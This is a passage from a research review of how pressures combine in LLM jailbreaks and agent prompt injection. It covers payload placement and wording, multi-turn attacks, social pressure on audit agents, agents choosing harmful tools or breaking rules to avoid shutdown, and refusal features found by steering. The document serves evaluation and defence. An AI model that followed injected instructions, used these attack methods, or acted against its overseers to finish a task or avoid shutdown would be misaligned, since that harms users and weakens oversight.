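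Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, took 537 conversations in which human red-teamers had broken a model's safeguards and put all the attacker's messages from each one into a single prompt, using three fixed layouts. Across four models, the single prompts succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 17.5 percentage points higher than with the original conversations.

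These figures favour the condensed prompts in two ways. Ha and colleagues took the best score from the three layouts but ran each original conversation once. They also scored only the last reply in a conversation, whereas the reply to a condensed prompt could contain answers to every request. The 17.5-point increase is therefore weak evidence that condensing makes attacks stronger.

Many of these attacks still worked when condensed into a single prompt, which contains no earlier concessions by the model and gives it only one opportunity to fail. This counts against treating escalation over turns as a separate cause that these attacks require. The gradual build-up may still matter, however, because the condensed prompt keeps the requests in the same order. Shuffling them would test this, much as reversing two techniques tests the effect of order within a single prompt.

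Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *DailySafe*, made the same change to ordinary conversations with no attacker, putting all the messages and photos into one request. In one conversation, a user cuts raw chicken on a board and later asks about preparing tomatoes on it, without saying that the board has been washed. Across 16 models, the change in the share of safe responses ranged from −10.8 to +6.5 points, with an average fall of 1.2 points. Seven models became safer and nine less safe. Many of the changes are small enough to be noise, but three models lost about 10 points, so those three seem to have been safer when the messages came as a conversation.

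### The model's own earlier replies

Some failures continue even when the user becomes less demanding. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), nearly all replies were safe at the start, but only about 45% were by the eleventh turn. Meanwhile, the simulated user's messages generally became safer, so the strength of the latest request can't explain the decline. Earlier requests, partial concessions and conversation length remain possible explanations, and the paper states that its results don't show that accumulated context is the sole cause.

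*SafeMT* (2025) found that models which accept images were more likely to give harmful responses after they had described a sensitive image themselves. This suggests that concessions in particular contribute to escalation, but a model willing to describe the image may simply be more permissive about that subject. Replacing the description with neutral text would distinguish between these explanations.

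Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this kind of replacement on ordinary tasks, such as writing code and querying databases. Users revealed the instructions for a task bit by bit. The researchers then replayed the same user messages with every earlier model reply changed to "Acknowledged". The average score for the final answers rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

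The average change was small, but some effects were large, in both directions. Removing the replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions and lowered them by 0.133 on coding, where the earlier replies presumably contained useful work. Four of the five models improved, but DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149. On a subset of 264 conversations, replacing the replies with a short "Acknowledged" improved scores by 0.069, and repeating the word to match the original length improved them by 0.068, so the gain there came from removing the replies' content and apparently not from shortening them.

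Li and colleagues also show why replays need a control. They chose 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with complete instructions, and replaced one earlier reply at a time. Scores rose by 0.148 on average. Some improvement was to be expected even without an edit, because a model that failed once may succeed when run again. On 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, they compared each edited replay with an unedited one, and the gain from editing was 0.085.

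These results concern task errors, not harmful compliance, but the same method could be used to test jailbreaks. An evaluator could replay an attacker's messages in three versions of the conversation, one with the model's concessions, one with neutral replies and one with refusals. If the attack succeeded equally often in all three, the concessions would not explain its success.

### Authority and consensus before and after a first answer

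A conversation can also change which kind of pressure works best. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Talked Out of the Truth* on five models that reason about images. They used questions about clocks, pathology slides, maths figures and social stereotypes, and kept only those a model answered correctly without pressure. The user then asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways: as a plain statement, a belief, a firm conviction, a claim of authority or a claim that others agreed.

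In the single-turn setting, the question and the pressure arrived together, while in the multi-turn setting the user applied the pressure after the model had answered. Islam and colleagues call this repeated pressure, but the user pushes only once. Both settings therefore have the same number of pressured replies and differ mainly in whether the model has already given its own answer.

The plain statement was the most effective pressure on average in both settings, but the relative ranking of authority and social consensus reversed between them. The table shows the share of questions on which each model adopted the wrong answer.

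| Model | Authority, single turn | Consensus, single turn | Authority, after an answer | Consensus, after an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.0% | 39.0% | 47.0% | 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 37.5% | 42.8% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 14.6% | 26.0% | 24.4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 65.4% | 68.7% | 57.0% | 67.3% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 39.3% | 39.0% | 1.0% | 14.5% |
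| Average | 45.1% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 41.3% |

On average, authority was 5.3 points higher than the other pressure on first contact and 6.5 points lower after the model had answered. The difference between the two pressures therefore depends on the setting, an interaction of about 12 points. Because the order of the pressures reverses, no change of scale can remove the interaction.

Islam and colleagues tested the reversal with a logistic regression on whether the model's written reasoning gave way. The odds of giving way to authority were 1.47 times the odds for consensus in the single-turn setting and 0.49 times in the multi-turn one. Both differences were statistically significant, which meets the stricter standard of showing the rise and the fall separately. When the two settings were pooled, the ratio was 0.85 and not significant, so an evaluator who saw only that result would have concluded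 that the two pressures were about equally strong.

The reversal is less uniform than the averages suggest. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly reversed in the table. GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemini 3 Flash still gave way slightly more often to authority after answering, and Mistral Small 4 gave way more often to consensus in both settings. But consensus became more effective relative to authority in all five models, so the interaction looks more general than the reversal. The researchers tested other wordings only in the single-turn setting, so the multi-turn ranking depends on one sentence for each pressure.

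The effect of answering first also varied by model. Averaged over the five pressures, Grok's rate of adopting the wrong answer fell from 36.9% to 10.8%, while Claude's rose from 40.1% to 51.2%.

### Paired tests of recent models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 commercial models. Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits when buyers worry about attacks that standard tests miss. The last column below, calculated from the published rates, gives the number of independent single-turn attempts that would match the multi-turn result.

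| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Gap, points | Attempts to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 | 10.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 | 5.3 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 | under 1 |
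| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 | under 1 |

Five to seven independent attempts could explain several of the increases, including the two largest. Real attempts at the same request are rarely independent across a whole set of requests, so retries would probably achieve less. The report has no control with an equal number of retries, and Conley and Chang say their comparison doesn't establish causes. The comparison does show that a low single-turn rate is a poor guide to how a model will do in their multi-turn test.

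Extra attempts can't explain the negative gaps, because more chances at the same request should not reduce success. The two tests used different sets of attacks, and the single-turn prompts may have been unusually effective against Amazon's Nova models. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) also found gaps in both directions in an early comparison, although it ran each prompt only once.

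Conley and Chang divided the multi-turn attacks into five strategy families. Averaged over models, Crescendo-style escalation succeeded least often, at 20.0%, and role-play most often, at 29.9%. Within each family, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points, so testing one model with one strategy would reveal little about other models. The report doesn't include a matched single-turn version of each strategy, so its results don't show which strategies gain most from a conversation. The ranking suggests, however, that gradual escalation isn't what makes multi-turn attacks succeed in this test.

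Reasoning made a larger difference than strategy. For Grok 4.1 Fast, turning reasoning on lowered the attack success rate by 10 points in single-turn attacks and by 45 points in multi-turn ones. If an attacker made five independent attempts at the single-turn rates, at least one would succeed 88% of the time without reasoning, almost exactly the measured multi-turn rate, and 75% of the time with it, far above the measured 43.5%. If the two sets of attacks are similar enough to compare, reasoning made each attempt less likely to succeed and also made further attempts less useful.

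Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, found a similar drop in attack success for another model, Kimi K2, from 97% to 42% with reasoning switched on. His attacks used up to six parallel conversations of five turns each for every request. If thirty independent attempts each had a 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed 96% of the time. Young also took his single-turn figures from earlier papers on other models. The comparison between the two versions of Kimi K2 is more informative than the one with single-turn attacks, because both versions faced the same attack method with the same maximum number of attempts.

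## Injected content and situational pressure in agents

A chat model reads everything the evaluator sends. An agent, which is a model that calls tools and reads what they return before choosing its next step, partly selects its own input. The travel assistant can't obey a line planted on a hotel page if it never opens that page. An injection's success rate is therefore a product:

success rate = P(read) × P(follow | read)

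P(read) is the chance that the agent reads the planted text, or payload, and P(follow | read) is the chance that it then carries out the instruction. A second pressure can change either one. For example, an agent might answer a hostile user quickly without calling any tools. This would protect it from an injection by lowering P(read), but wouldn't make it better at resisting a payload it did read.

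The payload's location may also affect how much authority it seems to have. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives tool outputs no authority by default, but a tool's description normally comes from the developer, so the same words may look more official in a description than in an output. The available tools also matter, since an agent without an email tool can't send private files to a stranger. Inside an organisation, the people who write to an agent have different ranks and interests. A senior auditor may be entitled to question an estimate, while the client's finance chief has a reason to want it changed.

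### Three experiments on placement

Three experiments vary where or when an agent encounters the injected payload. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) varies the payload's depth, meaning which tool call returns it. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) puts an identical payload in either a tool's description or its output. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares 36 places, such as code files, web pages and calendar entries, and three positions within each. Only the crossed factors in the table can show an interaction.

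| Study | Factors crossed | Factors varied singly |
|---|---|---|
| Rashidi | Depth with model; depth with turn limit | Wording, at depth 1 on one model |
| Sakib and colleagues | Description or output with model and type of task | Wording, in the description only |
| Guo and colleagues | Place, position, injected goal and reading order, in one task; place with model, within each type of task | Wording, at selected places only |

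### Depth and wording

Rashidi gave GPT-4o-mini 20 office tasks, each with a planned sequence of three tool calls, and ran each task once at every depth. The payloads contained claims of authority and urgency.

| Depth | Success rate | Runs that read the payload | Followed it after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 18 of 20 | 12 of 18 |
| 2 | 20% | 7 of 20 | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | 10% | 7 of 20 | 2 of 7 |
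| 4 | 0% | 4 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| 5 | 0% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 1 |

The success rate fell between depths 1 and 2 mostly because the agent finished some runs before reaching the payload. If the seven runs that read the payload at depth 2 had followed it as often as those at depth 1, the success rate would have been 23%, close to the measured 20%. Depths 4 and 5 are beyond the planned sequence, so an agent reaches them only by making extra calls.

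Rashidi suggests that agents also resist better at greater depth, perhaps because earlier harmless results have established the task. The evidence is thin. Fisher's exact test comparing 12 of 18 with 2 of 7 gives a p-value of about 0.18, and the tasks that reach a third tool call may differ from the rest. Guo and colleagues counted only payloads that the agent had read, and found little effect of reading order. GPT-5.4 followed 6.8% of payloads in the first place it read, then 3.5%, 5.4% and 4.9% in the next three. This is a different model and its rates are close to zero, but the result fits the view that depth reduces attack success mainly because agents are less likely to read deeper payloads.

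Rashidi also varied depth and model together. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the payload at any depth. Moving the payload from depth 1 to depth 4 lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points in the other model, but Haiku's rate could not fall because it was already zero at depth 1. In the 20 runs at that depth, Haiku called no tools in nine and called at least one tool without following the payload in the other 11. Forcing Haiku to use its tools would show how much of its apparent safety comes from not calling them.

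The turn limit didn't change the effect of depth. With limits of three, five and seven turns, success at depth 1 was 60%, 60% and 65%, and the rates at depths 2 and 3 were the same under all three limits. But most runs ended within three tool calls, so the limit rarely affected them.

Wording seemed to matter more. At depth 1, authoritative payloads succeeded in 12 of 20 runs (60%) and neutral ones in 5 of 20 (25%), with p = 0.054. Payloads that presented the instruction as helpful to the user succeeded in 11 runs, and those that assigned the agent a new role in 15. The observed gap between authoritative and neutral wording was 35 points, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 58 points. If one more neutral run had failed, the p-value would have been 0.023, below the usual 0.05 threshold.

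Rashidi calculates that 28 runs per wording would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap, but this assumes the true gap is the 35 points observed. A paired analysis would also help detect it, because every wording used the same 20 tasks. The sample is far too small to show whether the effect of wording depends on the task. Switching from authoritative to neutral wording reduced successes from three of four to none in calendar tasks but left them at two of four in deletion tasks. With only four tasks in each group, one changed reply would move a group's success rate by 25 points.

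The experiment also does not show whether wording and depth interact, because it varied wording only at depth 1. The product formula is a reasonable baseline because depth mainly changed how often the agent read the payload, which wording barely affected. If neutral wording cuts success by the same proportion at depth 2, the rate there should be 20% × 25/60, or about 8%. Adding the two effects would instead give 20 − 35 = −15%, which is impossible. An evaluator who used addition would find an interaction here even if the model responded to wording the same way at both depths.

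### The same words in a description or an output

Sakib and colleagues tested 13 models on tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. The tasks cover banking, travel, the messaging service Slack and general office work. An agent sees a tool's description before deciding whether to call the tool, and sees the tool's output only after calling it. The table gives average success rates for five of the models and for all 13.

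| Model | Payload in output | Payload in description | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% | −48.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% | 4.8% | −27.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% | −4.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% | +29.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% | +65.8 |
| All 13 models | 37.5% | 31.5% | −6.0 |

The average difference of 6 points masks large effects in opposite directions (a crossover), with a rise for Gemini and a fall for GPT-4.1. With at least 175 attempts per model in each location, both changes are far outside sampling error. Sakib and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression with and without the interaction between model and location. The test statistic and its degrees of freedom differ between the main text and the appendix, but the interaction is highly significant in either version.

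Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) switched order in safety when the payload moved between outputs and descriptions. About half would switch if the two rankings were unrelated, so knowing which of two models is safer against poisoned outputs barely helps predict which is safer against poisoned descriptions. The extra danger in descriptions is concentrated in a few models, though. Testing only outputs understated the worse of the two risks by 9.1 points on average, but by only 2.1 points with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 excluded.

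The more effective location for the payload also depends on the task. For Qwen3.5-Flash, moving the payload into the description raised success by 12.5 points in banking and lowered it by 38.1 points in Slack. Predicting a model's weaker location in one group of tasks from its results in the other three was correct 76.9% of the time. Always guessing "output" would be correct 60% to 65% of the time, depending on how ties are counted.

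These preferences looked less stable in a small follow-up outside AgentDojo. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 kept theirs, but Llama 3.3 70B reversed, with injections succeeding 25% of the time in outputs and 75% in descriptions. Each rate comes from four scenarios run five times at a setting that makes replies nearly the same across runs, so the follow-up provides little more than four independent cases per location.

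Sakib and colleagues varied the wording only within the description, and only on models already vulnerable to injection there. Their payload surrounded the instruction with a condition for acting, urgency, a justification and a claim to override earlier instructions. The full payload succeeded 42.2% of the time. Removing any one of these four parts raised success to between 46.7% and 58.3%, but removing all four lowered it to 21.7%. If the gains from removing each part were additive, removing all four would have raised success to about 82%.

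One explanation is that the parts substitute for one another, so three are as persuasive as four. Another is that the baseline is faulty, like the low plain-prompt score in the coding study by Jadhav and colleagues. The full payload may have been tested on different cases, because its 42.2% rate doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes in 60 runs, while the rates for the reduced payloads all do. Testing all 16 combinations of the four parts on the same cases would show which explanation is right.

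The effect of a defence depended on where the injection was placed. On banking tasks with three models, repeating the user's request after each tool output cut the attack success rate for injections in tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, while the rate for injections in tool descriptions went from 51.1% to 54.6%. Filtering out tools after inspecting their descriptions cut both rates to zero, but the agent then completed only 27.1% of its legitimate tasks, down from 64.6%.

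### Places and positions

Guo and colleagues also kept the payload fixed. They measured success only among payloads that the agent had read, which removes P(read) from the comparison. The table shows GPT-5.4's results on coding tasks for four of the seven injected goals. A README is a project's introductory document.

| Place | List all files | Write insecure database code | Copy the account file | Write a discriminatory function |
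|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| README | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| To-do file | 61% | 59% | 0% | 4% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 10% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 5% |

The effect of where an injection is placed depends on the attack's goal. The success rate was 56 points higher for a README than for a data file when the goal was to list files, but only 12 points higher for copying the account file and no higher for the discriminatory function. Part of this variation arises because some rates were close to zero, which left little room for a difference. The very high rates for tool descriptions agree with Sakib and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.4 ignored payloads in tool outputs but often followed them in tool descriptions. It is plausible that training against injected outputs taught the model to ignore instructions in tool outputs but not in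 tool descriptions.

Models differed in what they read and in how often they followed the payloads they found. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and to-do files in fewer than 5% of its coding runs, compared with 77% to 88% for code and data files. It often followed the few payloads it read in the README and to-do files, but an attacker who used only those files would rarely reach it. Overall, it followed 67.0% of the payloads it read in coding tasks, compared with 0.6% for GPT-5.6 and zero for Claude Opus 5.

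Injected payloads worked best at the end of a document. Moving the payload from the start to the end raised attack success from 39.5% to 51.2% in general tool use and from 2.3% to 5.7% in office workflows. The increase was larger in tool use in percentage points, but larger in workflows as a ratio. The two settings also used different models (GPT-4o and GPT-5.4), so these figures can't separate the effect of the setting from that of the model.

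Guo and colleagues ran one workflow task 1,440 times, crossing 24 reading orders, four places, five goals and three positions. This is the most complete factorial design of the three studies, but only about 5% of the payloads that the agent read succeeded. Fewer than 80 successes are therefore divided among 60 combinations of place, goal and position, even before separating them by reading order. The data could hardly support more than the published averages for place and for order.

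The researchers also trained a model to write better payloads. On goals absent from its training, a standard payload in a random place succeeded against GPT-4o 25.6% of the time, the same payload in the best-ranked place 34.7%, and the learned payload in the best-ranked place 62.7%. The interaction between wording and place can't be calculated from these figures, because they don't include the learned payload in a random place.

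In a test on GPT-5.4, three standard payloads never succeeded in the places that the trained attacker selected, but the attacker's own payload, which imitated a message from the user, worked in a third of 30 cases. The wording of a payload therefore matters even after the attacker has chosen where to put it, and a near-zero success rate for a fixed payload is weak evidence that a model is safe from injection.

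### Pressure from colleagues and clients

An agent can face pressure from people around it without any planted text. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), Wang had nine models estimate account balances for an auditor, using documents that supported half of management's explanation for a shortfall. The audit firm's partner, a colleague of equal rank or the client's chief financial officer then called the estimate too high or too low without offering evidence. The models included three versions each of GPT-6 and Claude 5.5.

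Wang continued each first reply separately with each of the 15 follow-up messages, so each comparison starts from the same estimate. The analysis uses the 371 first replies that matched the evidence. A reply counts as yielding if it moves the estimate in the requested direction by more than a small threshold.

The six GPT-6 and Claude models raised their estimates in 25% of trials when the partner asked for a higher figure, compared with 4% when a neutral message asked them to confirm or revise it. When the partner asked for a lower figure, which would favour the client's accounts, they lowered their estimates in about 2% of trials, compared with none under the neutral message. Requests from the CFO had almost no effect in either direction.

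Wang reports an interaction of 18.6 points between the partner's pressure and its direction. This interaction largely disappears on the log-odds scale, where the partner's request adds about 2.1 when it asks for a higher estimate and about 2.6 when it asks for a lower one, after a standard correction for the zero count. The partner's pressure may therefore be equally strong in both directions, with very different baselines. The difference in points still matters for the quality of the audit because it determines how many estimates change.

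More surprisingly, a career inducement made the models less likely to yield. The partner mentioned an upcoming promotion round, or the CFO mentioned a job at the client, and hinted that the auditor would have a good chance. Across all nine models, yielding fell to 3.5% of trials, from 13.1% when the same challenge came with an irrelevant sentence. Many models instead referred the matter to someone more senior.

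| Models | Challenger | Yielding, irrelevant sentence | Yielding, inducement | Referral, irrelevant sentence | Referral, inducement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | Partner | 7% | 4% | 1% | 72% |
| GPT-6 | CFO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Claude 5.5 | Partner | 11% | 3% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude 5.5 | CFO | 1% | 1% | 3% | 67% |

The challenge and the inducement together caused fewer failures than the challenge alone, so the fall in yielding is interference. Wang never offered an inducement without a challenge, so the design lacks one of the four conditions needed for an exact baseline. But even if an inducement alone never changed an estimate, adding the two effects would predict yielding in about 12% of trials, well above the observed 3.5%.

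The inducement's effect on referrals depended on who offered it. Claude models referred the CFO's hint in 67% of trials and the partner's in 3%. This may be because the professional code treats a client's job offer as a threat to independence but leaves a superior's hint of promotion more to the auditor's judgement. The client's offer may fail to sway the estimate because it is obviously improper, so a subtler inducement might be more effective.

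The irrelevant sentence was an important control. Qwen3.8 27B yielded to the partner in about 91% of trials with no added sentence, 42% with a remark about the time and place of a meeting, and 1% with the inducement. Without the control, the inducement would have appeared to cause the whole 90-point drop, although more than half of it came from adding any sentence at all.

### Hidden coordinators and safety instructions

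In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), Fukui varied both a team's structure and its safety instructions. Five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked under a visible leader, under a hidden coordinator (an orchestrator) or as equals. Their system prompts contained a short role description, either alone or after a long set of ethical rules. In the main task, an automated facility made increasingly coercive demands over 15 turns. Fukui ran each of the six combinations 25 times.

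The analysis relies on two indices built from the same three standardised counts: private monologue, protective words and sexual words.

dissociation = monologue + protective − sexual

pathology = monologue + sexual − protective

Organisation and instructions interacted for pathology (p = 0.002) but not for dissociation (p = 0.56). The formulas for the two measures differ only in the signs of the word counts, so whether organisation and instructions appear to interact depends on which combination of words the researcher treats as the problem. The paper's hypothesis summary marks the dissociation interaction as supported, but the statistic beside it is for the main effect of organisation.

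Hidden coordination raised the dissociation index compared with visible leadership, by almost one standard deviation under the long instructions. Part of this increase could come from the role prompts, because the hidden coordinator's prompt stated that team members couldn't directly see its statements, which is a good reason to write more private monologue. Fukui also acknowledges that nobody has systematically checked the keyword measures against human judgement, so these results are weak evidence of a safety failure.

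A second task, reviewing a software specification, had a more concrete outcome, but all 125 teams found at least one of three planted errors, so it could not show an effect of either factor. The keyword scorer also gave false positives on all 60 reviews of specifications without planted errors. Testing whether hidden coordination affects the work would require a harder task and a stricter scorer.

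### Stakes, goals and liability

Some agents break rules to finish a task or avoid being shut down, without anyone asking them to. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this toxic proactivity and tests for it in simulated dilemmas in coding, healthcare, cybersecurity and finance. Each dilemma offers three acceptable and three harmful tools, and one tool of each kind ends the run. The study measures the share of runs that end with the harmful one. That share depends heavily on the choice of tools, since an agent with more options might end the task differently.

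Starting from a baseline with high stakes, an explicit goal and severe warnings from the environment, the researchers changed one factor at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Harmful endings | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | |
| Low stakes | 88.2% | +17.9 |
| Only minor warnings | 98.7% | +28.4 |
| Implicit goal | 44.2% | −26.1 |
| Agent told that it is liable | 57.6% | −12.7 |
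| Agent told that the user is liable | 76.9% | +6.6 |

Higher stakes made these agents more careful, so not every stressful circumstance pushes a model towards failure. Each row changes only one factor, so the comparisons can't show how factors interact. For an implicit goal combined with agent liability, adding the effects in either percentage points or log-odds predicts about 31% harmful endings. This agreement is not evidence for that figure, because the two safeguards could reinforce each other or one could make the other redundant. For low stakes with only minor warnings, adding percentage points predicts 117%, so the 100% ceiling would hide any compounding.

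Wang and colleagues take the effects of liability and goal clarity as evidence that simple prompt changes can make agents safer. This interpretation is reasonable for an agent in the baseline situation, but a developer who wants to use both changes in a low-stakes setting would have to test that combination directly.

### The missing combination

None of these six experiments crosses injected content with all three of tone, role and escalation. Rashidi's payloads come closest, since some used an authoritative, urgent tone and others assigned a role, but no payload did both, and the tests included no hostile user or earlier conversation. In Fukui's study, the demands escalated in every condition, so the effect of escalation can't be separated from that of the rest of the task. A suitable experiment may exist elsewhere in the literature, but these six don't show how the factors interact when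 all are combined.

With two levels per factor, the missing experiment has 16 cells, or 320 runs on a set of 20 tasks like Rashidi's. The cost of model calls is no obstacle, since Rashidi's 120 runs for the depth experiment on GPT-4o-mini cost 2.5 US cents in total. Each main effect would compare 160 runs with the other 160, but estimating interactions well would require a larger sample.

The evaluator would have to record whether the agent read the payload in each run, because tone or escalation could change which tools it calls. The payload should appear in both a tool description and a tool output, since testing outputs alone would make Gemini 3 Flash look resistant. Each added pressure also needs a control, an irrelevant passage of similar length, or the evaluator could mistake the effect of a longer prompt for an interaction.

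## What happens inside the model when pressures combine

Researchers can tell from failure counts whether tone and role together cause more failures than a baseline predicts, but not whether the model processed the tone differently because of the role. To investigate that, they can read and change the internal states of open models, and they can compare the kinds of error that different causes would produce.

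### A score and a threshold

Suppose a model computes one score for each request and complies when the score exceeds 12. A harmful request starts at 0, a hostile tone adds 6, and an assigned role adds 7. The model never complies under either pressure alone but always complies under both, because together they bring the score to 13. Tone adds 6 whether or not the role is present, so the pressures don't interact inside the model, and the threshold produces the whole effect.

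Real requests start from different scores. If the starting scores follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 4, the model complies with 0.1% of requests under no pressure, 6.7% under tone alone, 10.6% under role alone and 59.9% under both. Adding percentage points predicts 17.1% for the combination, while adding log-odds predicts 86.2%. The result therefore counts as compounding by the first rule and interference by the second, even though the two pressures add up inside the model.

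Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, use a more formal threshold model to motivate a jailbreak detector. In their model, compliance occurs when

ω(F) · (r − b) > U

Here r lists the rewards of carrying out the task, b lists the penalties, U is a threshold that the model learns in training, and ω(F) is the set of weights that the framing F gives to each consideration. Changing the framing shifts these weights without changing the task.

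The effects of two framings add in this model if one doubles the weight on helping the user and the other halves the weight on possible harm. If both halve the weight on harm, the first removes half of the original weight and the second removes only a quarter. The internal score can therefore show an interaction even in a very simple model, but only experiments can establish whether this happens in a real language model.

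### Changing the internal score directly

Each layer of a language model represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases in those numbers. Researchers can estimate a direction for refusal by taking the average activations on requests the model refuses and subtracting the average on harmless requests. They can then add this direction during a new run, which is called steering, or remove it. If this changes how often the model refuses, the direction helps cause refusal. Researchers can also find thousands of directions, called features, with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions.

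Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, steered pairs of features in three open models. They trained a linear classifier on 2,800 examples to produce a refusal score, which is higher when the model is more inclined to refuse. For each pair they calculated

pairwise term = joint change in score − change from the first feature − change from the second

If two features lower the score by 1 and 2 separately and by 5 together, the pairwise term is −2. A negative term means the pair suppresses refusal more than the separate effects predict. The score is not a percentage, so limits at 0% and 100% can't create the interaction.

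Researchers closely examined two pairs of features in Llama-3.1-8B. One pair was code comments and web addresses, and the other was fictional dialogue and course material. On 200 harmful requests, they set each feature to nine strengths, from zero to four times a modest natural level. The pairwise interaction term was negative over 96.5% of the tested range for the first pair and 99.2% for the second. A purely additive internal score is therefore wrong for these pairs at most of the tested strengths.

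These results don't show how common such pairs are, because Peng and colleagues picked the two for their synergy after screening combinations of 25 features, which form 300 pairs. The percentages measure how much of the range had a negative term, not how large the term was. Strong steering may also push activations beyond their usual values. Some single features lowered the refusal score at first and then raised it as steering strength increased.

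The pairwise term helped predict which written framings work well together. For each model, the researchers wrote ten combined framings based on pairs with negative terms. They compared these with the stronger framing alone, combinations chosen for their large separate effects, and random combinations. In all six tests, covering three models and two attack methods, the pairs with negative terms had the highest first-attempt success rate, 2.5 to 5.6 points above the best alternative. The advantage is small, but it suggests that the interactions found by steering partly carry over to text.

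Evidence is mixed for features chosen less selectively. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, removed random subsets of 16 active features and checked how well the sum of the separate effects predicted the result. For grammatical agreement in Mistral-7B, the sum left only about 2% of the variation unexplained in the median prompt. When they added combinations of 16 steering directions to Llama-3.1-8B during a test of knowledge and reasoning, the sum of separate effects left 64% unexplained. Including interactions between every pair reduced this to 39%, some of which is fitting error.

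When the removals were half as large, adding their separate effects predicted the combined effect more accurately in eight of nine settings, so interactions may grow with the size of the disturbance. None of these tasks involved refusal. If refusal behaves similarly, the effects of mild pressures may nearly add up inside the model, while those of strong pressures do not.

### Features that matter only after others are gone

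Removing features that are inactive on a request can also add to the effect of removing active ones. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched two small models for features whose removal made the models comply with harmful requests. They found 2,538 such features in Gemma-2-2B and 110 in Llama-3.1-8B, of which 1,656 and 77 were inactive on the requests in question. Removing all of these features had a success rate on 861 requests of 33% in Gemma and 70% in Llama. When the researchers removed only the active ones, the rates were 12% and 43%.

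The likely explanation is that some features are redundant, so inactive ones take over when the active ones are removed. In Llama, 74% of the inactive features became active after the researchers removed the others. When the researchers artificially activated such features in Gemma, its responses described meditation as harmful, and at higher strengths it refused to discuss the topic.

Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score is above 5, and the score for a harmful request is 8. Feature A is active, and feature B is an inactive backup.

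| Features removed | Refusal score | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Refusal |
| A | 8, because B switches on | Refusal |
| B | 8, because B was silent | Refusal |
| A and B | 1 | Compliance |

The separate changes are both zero, so the pairwise term equals the joint change of −7. Testing one feature at a time would suggest that neither matters. An evaluator who tests one pressure at a time could make the same mistake if an assigned role suppresses A and a hostile tone suppresses B.

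Redundancy and two pressures crossing a threshold together look the same in the replies but differ in the internal score. If the pressures add up towards a threshold, each one alone moves the score even when the reply stays the same, whereas with a perfect backup neither does. Interference occurs in the opposite arrangement, where refusal requires two features at once. Suppressing either feature is then enough to prevent refusal, and suppressing the second has no further effect.

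Prakash and colleagues also compared two ways of finding features that matter. A linear classifier, which gives each feature its own weight, found features whose removal led to compliance on only 101 requests. A method that also modelled pairs of features did much better, but it ranked candidates by their similarity to features already known to matter, so the comparison may exaggerate the value of modelling pairs. Sparse autoencoders are also unstable, and the researchers cite a finding that two trained from different random starts share only about 30% of their features. They leave the effects of role-play and long conversations on the redundant features to future work.

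### Willingness to refuse and the ability to discriminate

A model may comply with more harmful requests because it has become less willing to refuse anything, or because it has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory separates these two changes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes the theory's basic case as an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. For refusal, the signal is a harmful request and the report is a refusal.

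Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from harmful and from harmless requests, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages, and measures response bias. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones that it refuses, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

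c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

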